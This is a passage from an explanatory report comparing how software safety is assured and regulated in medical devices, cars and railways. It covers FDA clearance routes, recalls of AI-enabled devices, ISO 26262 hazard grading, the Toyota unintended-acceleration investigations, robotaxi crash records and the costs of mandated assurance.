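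Four months before the Tyler accidents, Canada's radiation regulator had asked AECL to make certain faults force a complete reset, so that operators could not resume treatment by pressing one key. AECL instead cut the number of times an operator could resume from five to three.

Once the FDA knew about the Tyler accidents, it acted firmly. AECL had told hospitals to remove the cursor-up key and tape its switch open, but had not described the danger. The FDA declared the machine defective, demanded a proper warning and required a plan of repairs. It asked repeatedly for test plans and software documents, some of which did not exist. AECL revised the plan five times, and the final version included a hardware circuit that could shut off the beam independently of the software. After the last accident, the FDA and its Canadian counterpart had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine treatment with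 the machine until August 1987.

The wider lesson about hardware has been harder to enforce. In *The Therac-25*, a look back after 30 years, Leveson writes that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

### Four routes to the US market

The FDA had let the Therac-25 onto the market through premarket notification, now usually called 510(k) clearance after a section of the law. FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* explains how this differs from the other routes to market.

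| Route | Devices | What the manufacturer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt from review | Most of the lowest-risk devices | Nothing before sale, though general rules still apply |
| 510(k) clearance | Low to moderate risk, with a similar device already on the market | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the earlier one |
| De Novo | Low to moderate risk, with no similar device | The device is safe and effective enough under the controls set for its type |
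| Premarket approval | High risk | The device is safe and effective, without relying on a comparison |

Suppose a company has software that marks suspected bleeding on brain scans. To use the 510(k) route, it first finds a predicate, an earlier device with the same intended use. It then describes the differences and supplies data showing that they do not make the new product less safe or effective. These submissions now average more than 1,000 pages but often contain no trial on patients. If there is no suitable predicate, the company can make a De Novo request. If the FDA grants the request, the product becomes the first of a new type, and later companies can use it as their predicate.

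The comparison's reliability depends on the quality of the predicate and on how well the reviewer understands what has changed. On the Therac-25, the important change was that software had taken over the job of hardware that had been removed. The rule for modified aircraft had a similar weakness in the case of the 737 MAX. A product can also be compared with one that was cleared by comparison, so weak evidence can pass down a long chain. The FDA can break such a chain by ruling out a device as a predicate, and has done so for 1,758 devices since 1976, most of them since 2012.

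### What the FDA sees of the software

A manufacturer submits documents about its software rather than the program itself. The FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions, Final Guidance* (Fulmer, Paulsen and Deoras, 2023) lists ten items, including a risk assessment, the software requirements, system diagrams, test results and a version history. The manufacturer also lists every known bug it has not fixed, with the bug's likely effect on safety and the reason for leaving it.

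The amount of detail required in the documentation depends on the harm a fault could do. A ventilator needs "enhanced" documentation because a failure could kill the patient, while a forehead thermometer needs only "basic" documentation, which leaves out the detailed design and the tests of individual parts.

The FDA does not prescribe how manufacturers develop software. They can instead declare that they follow IEC 62304, the voluntary standard that sorts medical software into classes A to C. It covers planning, requirements, design, testing and release, but much of it concerns what happens after release. If a hospital reports that an infusion pump displays the wrong dose, for example, the manufacturer must record the problem, investigate it, warn those affected, control any change to the code, check that the fix works and look for similar reports. Unlike DO-178C, the standard does not require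 a particular level of test coverage.

Engineers choose the software's class after allowing for protection outside the software, according to MathWorks, a company that sells development tools. A hardware interlock can therefore lower the class and save work, which gives manufacturers a reason to keep the kind of protection that AECL removed. Manufacturers don't get this benefit under the FDA's two levels of documentation, because they have to assess the risk without counting any protective measures.

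Documents that follow the standard are not always useful. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy, reports that even some large companies write two sets of software requirements, one for auditors and one for developers. The institute blames a confused chapter in the standard. The standard dates from 2006. A draft of a new edition drew almost 1,500 comments in 2025, and the new edition may not appear until 2029.

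Since June 1997, the FDA's quality-system rule has legally required manufacturers of most devices that contain software to plan and review the design, and to validate the software, meaning to show that it meets users' needs. A revised rule took effect on 2 February 2026. It adopts an international standard, ISO 13485, whose requirements the FDA considers substantially similar to the old ones. FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* explains that inspectors can now read a company's internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews, which they could not do under the old rule. A certificate from a private auditor does not exempt a company from inspection.

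### What recalls show about reliability

Nobody publishes a failure rate for medical software comparable to accidents per flight hour, so recalls are the usual substitute. A recall is often a repair or a software update, and does not always remove the device from use.

The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) reports an analysis of 3,140 recalls between 1992 and 1998. Software caused 242 of them, or 7.7%. In 192 of those, the manufacturer had introduced the defect while changing the software after its first release.

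This suggests that even a careful review before sale would miss most of the defects that lead to recalls. The analysis does not show that a change is riskier than a first release, because it does not give the number of changes, and a product may go through dozens. Most of these recalls also came before the 1997 rule, so they are better evidence of why the FDA wanted controls on design and changes than of how well those controls work.

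For more recent years, the FDA states that fewer than 2% of 510(k) devices have a recall in either of the two more serious classes each year. This figure covers recalls for every cause, from faulty software to contaminated packaging. If the rate were exactly 2% a year and recalls fell on devices at random, about 18% of devices would have at least one within ten years.

Recall counts can make devices look more or less safe than they are. A company that monitors its products closely may recall more of them than a careless competitor. One recall may cover a handful of machines and another hundreds of thousands, and the totals do not reflect how often people use a device. Some faults are never discovered or reported. In 1989 a congressional watchdog reported that the FDA knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures involving devices in hospitals. Reporting rules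 have tightened since then, but recall data still cannot show that medical software is as safe as avionics.

### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

The FDA publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised, which allows a closer look at how review before sale relates to later problems. Most of these devices analyse medical images. The 2026 paper *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* counts 1,059 radiology products among the 1,357.

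*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. It found 182 recall events involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the events. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all 510(k) devices. Part of the difference may be because many AI devices are too new to have had a late recall.

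The researchers also used the FDA's public summaries to sort devices by whether the manufacturer had reported testing them on existing patient data, in a forward-looking trial, or not at all. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds, which the researchers thought might reflect pressure from investors to launch quickly.

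A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link. It followed 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled.

| Clinical study reported? | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 2.6% |
| No | 218 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 7.2% |

The differences shrank when Ren and colleagues allowed for other features of the devices. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a 3.7% chance of recall within a year if it had a clinical study and 4.9% if it did not. The estimated rate of recall was 39% higher when information was missing, but the plausible range ran from 16% lower to 252% higher.

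Hardware probably explains some of the gap between the two studies. Ren and colleagues found recalls for 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device, but only 2.1% of software-only products. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this difference, so their figures could partly reflect the kinds of product that large companies make. However, Ren and colleagues adjusted for problems that users and manufacturers had reported. If poor testing leads to those problems, and the problems lead to recalls, this adjustment would hide some of the effect of poor testing.

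Both studies rely on what manufacturers made public, so they may miss tests that companies ran but did not report. Lee and colleagues also left out software updates that were not labelled as recalls. The evidence is consistent with a benefit from clinical testing, but it does not establish how many recalls a stricter requirement would prevent.

### Approving changes in advance

Controlling changes is more pressing for learned models, because a developer can improve a model by retraining it on new data. Under the ordinary rules, a manufacturer needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If every retraining needed a review, manufacturers might leave outdated models in use.

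In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve some changes ahead of time, through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and can then make the changes it describes without another review. FDA guidance divides a plan for an AI-enabled device into three parts:

- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, and whether they will apply to every copy of the device or only to some.
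- **Modification protocol:** how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, including the results that a new version has to achieve.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, and how the manufacturer will limit the risks.

For the brain-scan software, a plan might allow retraining so that the program works with another brand of scanner. It could require the new version to find at least 95% of bleeds in a set of test scans not used in training, with no more false alarms than before. The company could not use the plan to release a version that missed either target, or to add tumour detection, because that would change the product's intended use.

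The law also guards against gradual drift by requiring any other company that uses the device as a predicate to compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not one the manufacturer has since changed under its plan.

These plans address the kind of defect that caused most of the software recalls of the 1990s, but they rely on the manufacturer to run its own tests honestly and choose test data that represent the device's patients. The manufacturer must also know in advance what it will change and how to measure success. This is feasible for a program that marks bleeding on scans but much harder for a model that produces open-ended text, because a change meant to improve one kind of answer can alter many others.

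### Generative AI and software outside review

Much health software never goes through FDA review. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded several kinds from the definition of a medical device, including administrative software, many electronic health records and programs that promote general wellness. It also excluded some software that advises doctors, but only if the software does not analyse medical images or signals and lets the doctor review the basis for its advice instead of relying mainly on the output.

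In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its approach to this last group. Its earlier guidance had treated giving a single specific recommendation as a reason to regulate software. The agency now generally does not intend to enforce device requirements for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

Whether a product is a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it for. A general chatbot that answers questions about symptoms can therefore remain outside review, while a similar product sold to treat depression would need authorisation. On 6 November 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts whose advice does not bind the agency, discussed a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with depression. It then considered versions that people could buy without a prescription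 or that would make the diagnosis themselves.

In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper about assessing the risk of generative AI devices, evaluating them before sale and monitoring them afterwards (FDA, 2026). The paper is not a rule. It proposes judging a device by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, supports that approach but wants the FDA to refine it. The examples in its comments range from tools that give patients information to systems that can start clinical orders, which would be agents in the sense used here.

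The proposal drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists. One difficulty is that many device makers build on a large model from another company and cannot inspect it. The FDA suggested that model developers could send it confidential files about their models, and it could consult those files when reviewing a device. A lawyer quoted in Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026) compares this to an existing arrangement for drugs, in which the maker of a gel capsule can tell the FDA what the capsule contains without telling the drug company. Model developers would take part voluntarily, so a device maker could still depend on a model for which the FDA had no file.

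## Cars: self-certification, recalls and liability

No US regulator approves a car's safety before it goes on sale, however much software controls the car, whereas the FDA has to clear most medical devices of moderate risk. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets the federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has run a compliance testing programme since 1968. The EU uses type approval, under which an authority verifies that a vehicle complies before the maker can market it, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards*.

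NHTSA's *Recommended Best Practices for Importers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* defends self-certification as cheaper and faster, so that new safety technology reaches the market sooner. The American Automotive Policy Council, which represents US carmakers, argues that companies test with a margin for error because they are responsible if a car fails to meet the standards.

NHTSA (2020) explains that the federal standards set a minimum level of performance. None specifies how a manufacturer must develop software, and the accelerator standard illustrates why that is hard to change. It requires the throttle, which controls engine power, to return to idle when the driver releases the pedal or when part of the linkage breaks. That wording suits springs and cables. In 2012, after complaints that Toyotas had sped up by themselves, NHTSA proposed new tests for electronic throttles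 and a requirement for a brake override, which cuts engine power when the driver presses the brake while the accelerator is down.

The agency withdrew both proposals seven years later. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Accelerator Control Systems* (2019) explains that manufacturers had already voluntarily fitted brake overrides to all light vehicles of the 2018 model year, and that the throttle had become so integrated with a car's other software that testing it separately was impractical. The agency considered ISO 26262, the industry's voluntary standard for electronic safety, but found it hard to derive performance requirements from a guide to the design process. Aviation relies on evidence of how engineers did their work, which a regulator that tests only finished cars cannot demand.

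### Why companies follow a voluntary standard

Contracts apply the most direct pressure. Carmakers buy much of their software and electronics from suppliers, and ISO 26262 requires the two companies to agree in writing on who will do which safety work. A supplier that cannot show its part meets the agreed grade may lose the order.

Manufacturers face costs from recalls and lawsuits after they sell a car. If they find a safety defect, they have to report it and offer a repair, even if the car meets every federal standard. If they are sued, they have to justify to a jury any failure to follow the industry's usual practice.

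These pressures can work without a rule, as the spread of brake overrides shows. But carmakers fitted the overrides after a scandal and while a rule was under discussion, so their spread is weak evidence of what the market would do alone.

### One hazard, from rating to requirements

Becker, Nasser and Attioui (2020), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Accelerator Control System*, applied the early stages of ISO 26262 to the accelerator of a generic electric car. They listed 19 functions and identified 132 possible malfunctions, such as a function stopping, doing too much or acting without a request. From this and a second method of analysis, they identified seven hazards, including uncontrolled propulsion, in which the car drives itself forward against the driver's wishes.

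They then used 69 situations to rate the hazards on the standard's three measures, exposure (E), severity (S) and controllability (C). The front-wheel-drive grade below comes from applying the standard's grid to their ratings.

| Hazard and situation | E | S | C | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled propulsion at 100–130 km/h in heavy traffic, rear-wheel drive | 4 | 3 | 3 | D |
| The same, front-wheel drive, which is easier to control | 4 | 3 | 2 | C |
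| Loss of power above 130 km/h in heavy traffic on a slippery road with poor visibility | 2 | 3 | 3 | B |

A hazard takes the highest grade it receives in any situation, so uncontrolled propulsion is ASIL D. A feature that works only while the car is stationary, such as one that stops it rolling back on a hill, can be ASIL B because any collision would begin at low speed. Analysts disagreed on the grade for two of the seven hazards. Becker and colleagues found no public statistics on how well drivers control such situations, so this part of the grade depends on judgement.

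The next step is a safety goal for the whole car, which here is that it must not accelerate uncontrollably by more than a set amount for longer than a set time. Becker and colleagues did not specify either number. They derived 112 functional safety requirements from the seven hazards, including 49 for the computer that determines how much power the motor should deliver.

Meeting a requirement at ASIL D is expensive, so ISO 26262 lets engineers split it between two independent parts, each developed to a lower grade. One computer might calculate the power while a second cuts it off if the driver brakes and the car keeps accelerating. Both parts can then be ASIL B, because the car is dangerous only if both fail. The split is invalid if one fault can make both parts fail, such as a fault in a shared power supply or a mistake in a shared requirement. As with separately written programs, testing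 cannot confirm independence at the failure rates that matter, so engineers have to argue for it from the design.

### What NASA could not find

Toyota's 2005 Camry also had a second processor to check the first, and lawyers and engineers later argued about how much it protected the driver. By 2010, investigators had traced some cases of unintended acceleration to floor mats that trapped the pedal and to pedals that stuck. NHTSA asked NASA whether the electronics could also cause it.

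NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) focused on the 2005 Camry. Engineers used automated tools to analyse more than 280,000 lines of code. They also subjected six cars to strong electromagnetic interference, choosing cars whose owners had complained. They found no electronic fault that explained the reports of a wide-open throttle, but they did identify two theoretical causes: a specific pair of electrical faults in the pedal sensors, and a malfunction in the main processor that the second processor failed to detect.

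Ray LaHood, then the US transportation secretary, said there was no electronic cause, "Period", as IEEE Spectrum reported. NASA had been more careful, writing that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur". Owners reported unintended acceleration of all kinds about once in 1.4 billion miles. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is once in about 47 million hours, so a few months of testing had almost no chance of reproducing an event by luck. NASA also did not assess Toyota's development process, so its findings can't be used to judge the company's assurance work.

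### What the plaintiffs' experts could not prove

In 2007 Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry left an exit ramp in Oklahoma and crashed, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. At the trial in 2013, the plaintiffs relied on Michael Barr, a software engineer whose team had studied Toyota's code for about 18 months. His slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, list several points on which NASA's information had been wrong or missing.

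| Protection | What NASA had understood | What Barr reported |
|---|---|---|
| Second copies of critical data | Always kept | Missing for the throttle command and key operating-system data |
| Hardware correction of memory errors | Present | Absent |
| Use of the stack, a limited area of working memory | Less than half | 94%, before counting some functions |
| Code on the second processor | Not supplied | Reviewed; it could miss failures of the main processor |

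Barr's theory centred on one of the main processor's 24 programs, which he called Task X. It calculated the throttle angle from the pedal and also ran all five of the main processor's fail-safe modes. If corrupted memory stopped Task X, the throttle could stay open and the fail-safe modes would not run. In a test where Task X stopped, a car with its cruise control set to 68 miles an hour accelerated past 90. If the driver's foot was already on the brake when the task stopped, the second processor did not act until the driver lifted that foot completely off the brake, which few people would do in an emergency.

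He also found that Toyota had no system for tracking bugs. One of its engineers testified that Toyota did not receive the second processor's code from the supplier and so did not review it. An independent reviewer under DO-178C or EN 50128 should have noticed both failures.

Barr could not show that Task X had stopped in Bookout's car. He acknowledged that he could not identify the specific defect with certainty, and the car recorded nothing that would settle the question. Koopman (2014), the plaintiffs' other software expert, points to 150 feet of skid marks as a sign that the throttle was open while Bookout braked. But she had already braked to take the exit. Once her foot was off the accelerator, Task X should have closed the throttle within a fraction of a second, and if the task had stopped after that, the throttle would have stayed closed. The theory therefore seems to work only if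 a fault also opened the throttle. Barr thought a single memory corruption could both stop the task and open the throttle, but nobody found evidence of one in the car.

The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million. The parties settled before the jury could set punitive damages, and lawyers who spoke to the jurors afterwards thought they had been ready to punish the company, according to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a firm critical of NHTSA.

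In a similar case from Georgia, *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing, Sales Practices*, federal judge James Selna (2013) allowed narrower testimony. He let Barr explain how a task could stop and why the fail-safes might not respond, but barred him from testifying that this had caused the crash. He let the design-defect claim continue because Georgia law does not require a plaintiff to identify the exact defect. He also let experts testify about coding standards that Toyota had not followed, although they were voluntary.

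The findings of the two investigations are compatible. NASA could not find a fault that caused the complaints, and Barr showed that the design made one possible. Liability gave Toyota and its competitors a reason to write better code, but it took effect years after the cars went on sale and may have punished the company for a crash its software did not cause. A recorder that logged software failures would have helped show whether the software was at fault.

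### Recalls and remote updates

NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) counts 891 vehicle recalls in 2025, covering 29.3 million vehicles. It also counts the vehicles in recalls that manufacturers carried out wholly or partly by remote update, but it gives no total for software recalls.

| Year | Vehicles recalled (millions) | In recalls using remote updates (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
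| 2021 | 28.9 | 2.0 | 7% |
| 2022 | 31.0 | 5.2 | 17% |
| 2023 | 34.8 | 2.7 | 8% |
| 2024 | 29.4 | 6.8 | 23% |
| 2025 | 29.3 | 4.4 | 15% |

Private counts of software recalls differ. The data company Recall Masters found 119 campaigns in 2025 covering almost 8.2 million vehicles, according to Auto Remarketing's *One automaker accounted for almost half of 2025’s recalled vehicles, report finds*. AutoSoftToday, a website that tracks recalls, lists 232 campaigns covering nearly 18 million vehicles in its *Software Recall Statistics*. The two probably define software recalls differently, since a software update can also compensate for a mechanical fault.

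A few large recalls drive the yearly changes in the number of vehicles recalled, so the totals are a poor measure of danger. In 2024, three Tesla recalls covered about 4.7 million vehicles, and one of them enlarged the lettering on warning lights.

Remote updates have a clear safety benefit. In the 2024 recall campaigns that NHTSA analysed, owners had only 73% of recalled vehicles repaired on average. An update that installs itself can reach nearly the whole fleet without anyone visiting a dealer.

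Remote updates also make mistakes cheaper for the manufacturer, which is the incentive Anderson described for ordinary software. Repeat repairs are consistent with the concern that manufacturers will test less as a result. Volvo recalled 413,151 vehicles in May 2025 over rear-view camera software and had to replace the remedy in December, after repairing more than 92% of them. Polestar needed three attempts to fix the cameras on 27,816 cars, according to AutoSoftToday's *2025 Automotive Software Recalls*. Nobody knows whether these companies would have tested more if repairs cost more. We would need defect rates for similar software with and without remote updates to show that updates have made manufacturers careless, and recall data does not provide them.

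Carmakers still have more reason to be careful than most software vendors. A safety defect requires a recall however the company repairs it, so the company must report it publicly, and injured people can sue. Countries that apply the UN's rules on software updates also require manufacturers to have an approved process for managing updates and to get the approval authority's agreement for any change that affects a car's type approval.

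### Hazards without a fault

ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctioning electronics, but an automated car can be dangerous even when every part works as designed. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. No component had broken, but US investigators found that the software kept reclassifying her and had no provision for pedestrians outside a crossing.

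ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that can arise without a malfunction. Engineers look for conditions that the system could fail to handle, such as low sun, an unusual vehicle or a driver who trusts the automation too much. They then change the design or restrict where the car may drive, and test for conditions they missed, though they can never be sure they have found them all.

Removing the driver also undermines the ASIL calculation, because an engineer can no longer lower a grade on the grounds that the driver would brake or steer away. The engineer can still lower it if a passenger or another road user could prevent the harm.

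UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the whole automated vehicle. Koopman led the drafting. The standard lists subjects the case has to address, from sensor failures to how the company will learn from incidents, and calls for independent assessment. It sets no pass mark or required number of test miles.

Neither standard fully explains how to assure a learned model, which has no line of code for "stop for pedestrians" that an engineer could trace to a requirement. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on setting safety requirements for the model, justifying the choice of training and test data, analysing the model's errors and monitoring it in use. The evidence it requires is about data and performance rather than the links from requirements to code that DO-178C relies on. All of these car standards are voluntary in the United States.

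### Rules for automated driving

UN vehicle regulations apply in Europe, Japan and many other places that use type approval. One of them, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep their lane by themselves on motorways. In January 2026 a UN working group agreed a draft covering automated driving in general and sent it to its parent forum for adoption. Under the draft, a manufacturer must have a safety management system and a safety case, pass track and road tests, and monitor its vehicles in service. These requirements are much closer to those for railways and aircraft than to traditional car regulation.

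The United States has no equivalent approval. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, though in June 2025 it relaxed the requirements for minor crashes. It also made American-built cars eligible for exemptions from standards that assume a human driver. Zoox, an Amazon company whose cars have no steering wheel or pedals, received the first such exemption in August 2025. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in early 2026, would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case.

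Some states require companies to get a permit before they operate driverless cars. California suspended the permits of the robotaxi company Cruise in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. The state also accused Cruise of withholding part of the video of the crash. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year.

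### The crash record of driverless cars

The robotaxi company Waymo has the longest public record. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) studied its cars in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, counting only miles with nobody in the driver's seat. They compared Waymo's crash rates, based on the crash reports that NHTSA requires, with human crash rates for similar vehicles and roads in the same areas.

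Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. They had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death, though that figure is based on only a handful of events. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo's cars.

Waymo employees wrote the study, but outsiders can check the crash reports. The comparison with human drivers is less certain, because people do not report every minor crash and researchers have to estimate how many go unreported. The study's 56.7 million miles are also too few to compare deaths. Americans have slightly more than one road death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one over that distance.

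An average can also hide a specific weakness. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses. The company had already updated the software, but Austin's school district reported more violations after the update.

The results are strong evidence that a learned system can drive more safely than people in places its developer has chosen and mapped. The system had no federal safety approval, so such approval cannot explain the results. Waymo had its own safety process, needed to keep its state permits and had a great deal to lose from a serious crash, but the study cannot separate the effects of these factors. Cruise operated under the same federal rules and on some of the same streets, but had a much worse outcome.

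## What mandated assurance costs and who pays

NHTSA prefers self-certification partly because it considers approval before sale slower and more expensive. Under approval, manufacturers pay engineers to do the assurance work, pay fees to regulators and assessors, and lose money while they wait for a decision. Some safety improvements also arrive late or never because getting them approved costs too much, a loss that does not appear in anyone's accounts.

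### Engineering labour

A cost study for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management organisation, provides some of the few public figures for aviation software. It estimates, from industry experience, how many lines of finished code an engineer produces per day at each DO-178B level. The last column below shows the labour these rates imply for a 100,000-line program, assuming 220 working days a year.

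| Level | Lines per engineer per day | Person-years for 100,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 to 12 | 38 to 150 |
| B | 8 to 20 | 23 to 57 |
| C | 15 to 40 | 11 to 30 |
| D | 25 to 64 | 7 to 18 |

Since a programmer can type 12 lines in a few minutes, the rates make sense only if they spread all the work, including requirements, reviews, tests and records, over the finished code. If we assume for illustration that an engineer costs $200,000 a year with overheads, the program costs $8 million to $30 million at Level A and $1.4 million to $3.6 million at Level D.

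The mandate accounts for only part of this amount. One engineer estimates that a good team writing important but not life-critical software for embedded computers produces up to 16 lines per person per day. At that rate the same program takes 28 person-years, so Level A would add 10 to 120 person-years. Companies would also do some of the extra work without a rule, although few said in the FAA's survey that they would keep spending as much on MC/DC.

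Better data is scarce because avionics companies keep their costs secret. *Software Assurance Approaches, Considerations, and Limitations* (Heimdahl, Leveson and colleagues, 2016), a study for the FAA, relied partly on conversations with manufacturers. Industry estimates put programming at 20% to 25% of the total effort, but Heimdahl and colleagues thought the true share was closer to 5%.

That share limits what a company can save by generating code automatically. Esterel Technologies, which sold a code generator, claimed that its tools could cut development costs by 60%: 20 points from programming, 30 from testing individual units and 10 from later tests. Heimdahl and colleagues considered this unrealistic. A trusted generator guarantees only that the code matches the model it came from, so engineers still have to test whether the model meets the requirements.

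Certification can also cost more than developing the product. Aviation Week's *What Is The Certification Tipping Point?* reports that this happened for the first time at the avionics company Rockwell Collins. It attributes the rise in certification costs to the difficulty of getting approval in several countries and to more closely connected cockpit systems.

### Fees and clinical trials

Regulators' fees are small compared with these sums. In fiscal year 2027, a company pays $28,653 for a 510(k) submission, $191,020 for a De Novo request and $636,732 for premarket approval, according to FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*. Small businesses pay a quarter of those amounts. Most manufacturers also pay $13,785 a year to register each site. The application fees rose by 10% from the year before, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. American aircraft makers pay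 delegated reviewers instead of the FAA.

Most of the cost comes from producing the evidence. Two estimates for medical devices show how much the estimated cost depends on what researchers count. *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation* (Makower, Meer and Denend, 2010) surveyed 204 companies, most of them small. *Estimated Cost of Developing a Therapeutic Complex Medical Device in the US* (Sertkaya, DeVries and colleagues, 2022) built a model from trial registries, FDA records, commercial cost data and interviews with nine experts.

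| | Makower and colleagues | Sertkaya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Backers or authors | Device makers' and venture capital associations | US health department staff and a research contractor |
| Average cost of a high-risk device | $94 million (about $119 million in 2018 dollars) | $54 million in 2018 dollars |
| Part linked to the FDA | $75 million on all stages involving the FDA | $1.9 million on FDA review; $32 million on clinical trials |

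The survey counted a company's running costs during FDA review, which is reasonable for a start-up with one product but not for a large company with other income. Its $75 million figure also includes work, such as trials, that a careful company might do even if no rule required it. For devices that used the 510(k) route, respondents reported an average cost of $31 million, of which $24 million was linked to the FDA.

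The survey's lead author ran a device company and worked for a venture capital firm. The accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers checked the calculations but not the method, and companies with complaints may have been more likely to reply. The later study has fewer obvious sources of bias, but its figure for work before clinical trials comes from expert opinion. Neither estimate separates out software costs, and both include the cost of inventing the product.

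Sertkaya and colleagues estimated that 14% of high-risk devices that enter development reach the market. After allowing for failures and the return investors could have earned elsewhere, they put the average development cost at $522 million (95% confidence interval: $205 million to $3.4 billion). FDA review accounts for 0.5% of that.

### The cost of waiting

Companies in the 2010 survey said a 510(k) device took ten months from filing to clearance, compared with seven months for the whole process in Europe. For high-risk devices, they reported 54 months in the United States and 11 in Europe. The FDA's figure for high-risk devices was about nine months.

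In these figures, the FDA counted from the formal application, while companies counted from their first conversation with the agency, which usually came before the clinical trial. For devices approved between 2013 and 2018, Sertkaya and colleagues found an average of 17 months from application to approval, and 57 months for the main clinical trial. Most of the wait is therefore spent gathering evidence, although the FDA influences how much evidence is needed.

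Delay is expensive for a company with nothing else to sell. The trade magazine ODT, reporting on the survey, put the cost at more than $740,000 a month for a high-risk device and $520,000 for a 510(k) device. At the higher rate, the 43-month gap with Europe costs about $32 million, a third of the reported cost of the product.

Respondents said American patients also had to wait, getting the companies' devices an average of two years later than patients elsewhere. Some of this delay was the companies' choice. In another survey, funded by the Institute for Health Technology Studies, 76% of respondents' companies had recently launched a device abroad first. Today's Medical Developments reports that 22% blamed the cost of American trials and 14% cited quicker and easier regulation elsewhere.

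Delaying a device's approval harms patients only if the device works. Makower and colleagues knew of no evidence that faster approval had made European patients less safe. But in 2017 the EU adopted stricter rules after a scandal over breast implants that a French company had filled with industrial silicone.

### Safety equipment that pilots cannot afford

Certification has kept safety equipment out of small aircraft. An angle-of-attack indicator, for example, can warn a pilot that the wings are about to lose lift. The Flight Safety Foundation wrote that the certification standards left many such products unavailable or unaffordable for most pilots of small aircraft. As a result, pilots flew without them or carried uncertified handheld devices, which can be distracting.

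The problem affected a large fleet, with more than 200,000 aircraft in general aviation, which covers most private flying, by the FAA's 2011 count. That year the agency wanted new rules that would make it easier to fit safety equipment to older aircraft. Congress told it in 2013 to streamline its reviews of small aircraft. In 2016 the FAA replaced detailed design requirements with rules about performance, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency.

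### A mandate that cost twenty times its estimated benefit

In 2008 Congress required many American railways to install positive train control, which automatically slows or stops a train to prevent collisions, derailments from speeding and certain other accidents. According to GAO's *Department of Transportation, Federal Railroad Administration* (2010), the regulator expected the system to cost $13.2 billion over 20 years and bring $674 million in benefits at a discount rate of 3%, or $9.5 billion and $440 million at 7%.

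This money paid for equipment on locomotives and beside the track, communications, maintenance and software, and most of it was not spent on assurance. The figures show what a safety mandate can cost, but they do not isolate the cost of checking a signalling program.

The rule might still have paid for itself if it had helped railways run more trains or use less fuel. Resor, Smith and Patel estimated total benefits of $2.2 billion to $3.8 billion a year. The consultancy Oliver Wyman later put the business benefits at no more than $413 million over 20 years, less than Resor and colleagues expected in a single year. The railways' trade association, which opposed the cost, promoted the Oliver Wyman study, according to the train drivers' union BLET. Resor and colleagues certainly underestimated the cost. They expected installation on the main freight network to cost $2.3 billion to $4.4 billion,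 but the largest freight railways eventually spent $11.2 billion.

Congress does not seem to have weighed these numbers. The hearings and committee reports behind the law contain no analysis of costs, benefits or alternatives, according to Ellig, an economist at the Mercatus Center, a think tank that often criticises regulation.

The benefits also came late. Congress moved the deadline from 2015 to 2018 and allowed extensions to the end of 2020. Accident investigators identified 22 accidents between 2008 and 2018 that the system could have prevented, according to GAO's *Commuter Rail* (2024). Installing it first on the most dangerous lines might have prevented many of them for much less money.

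### Why buyers accept the bill

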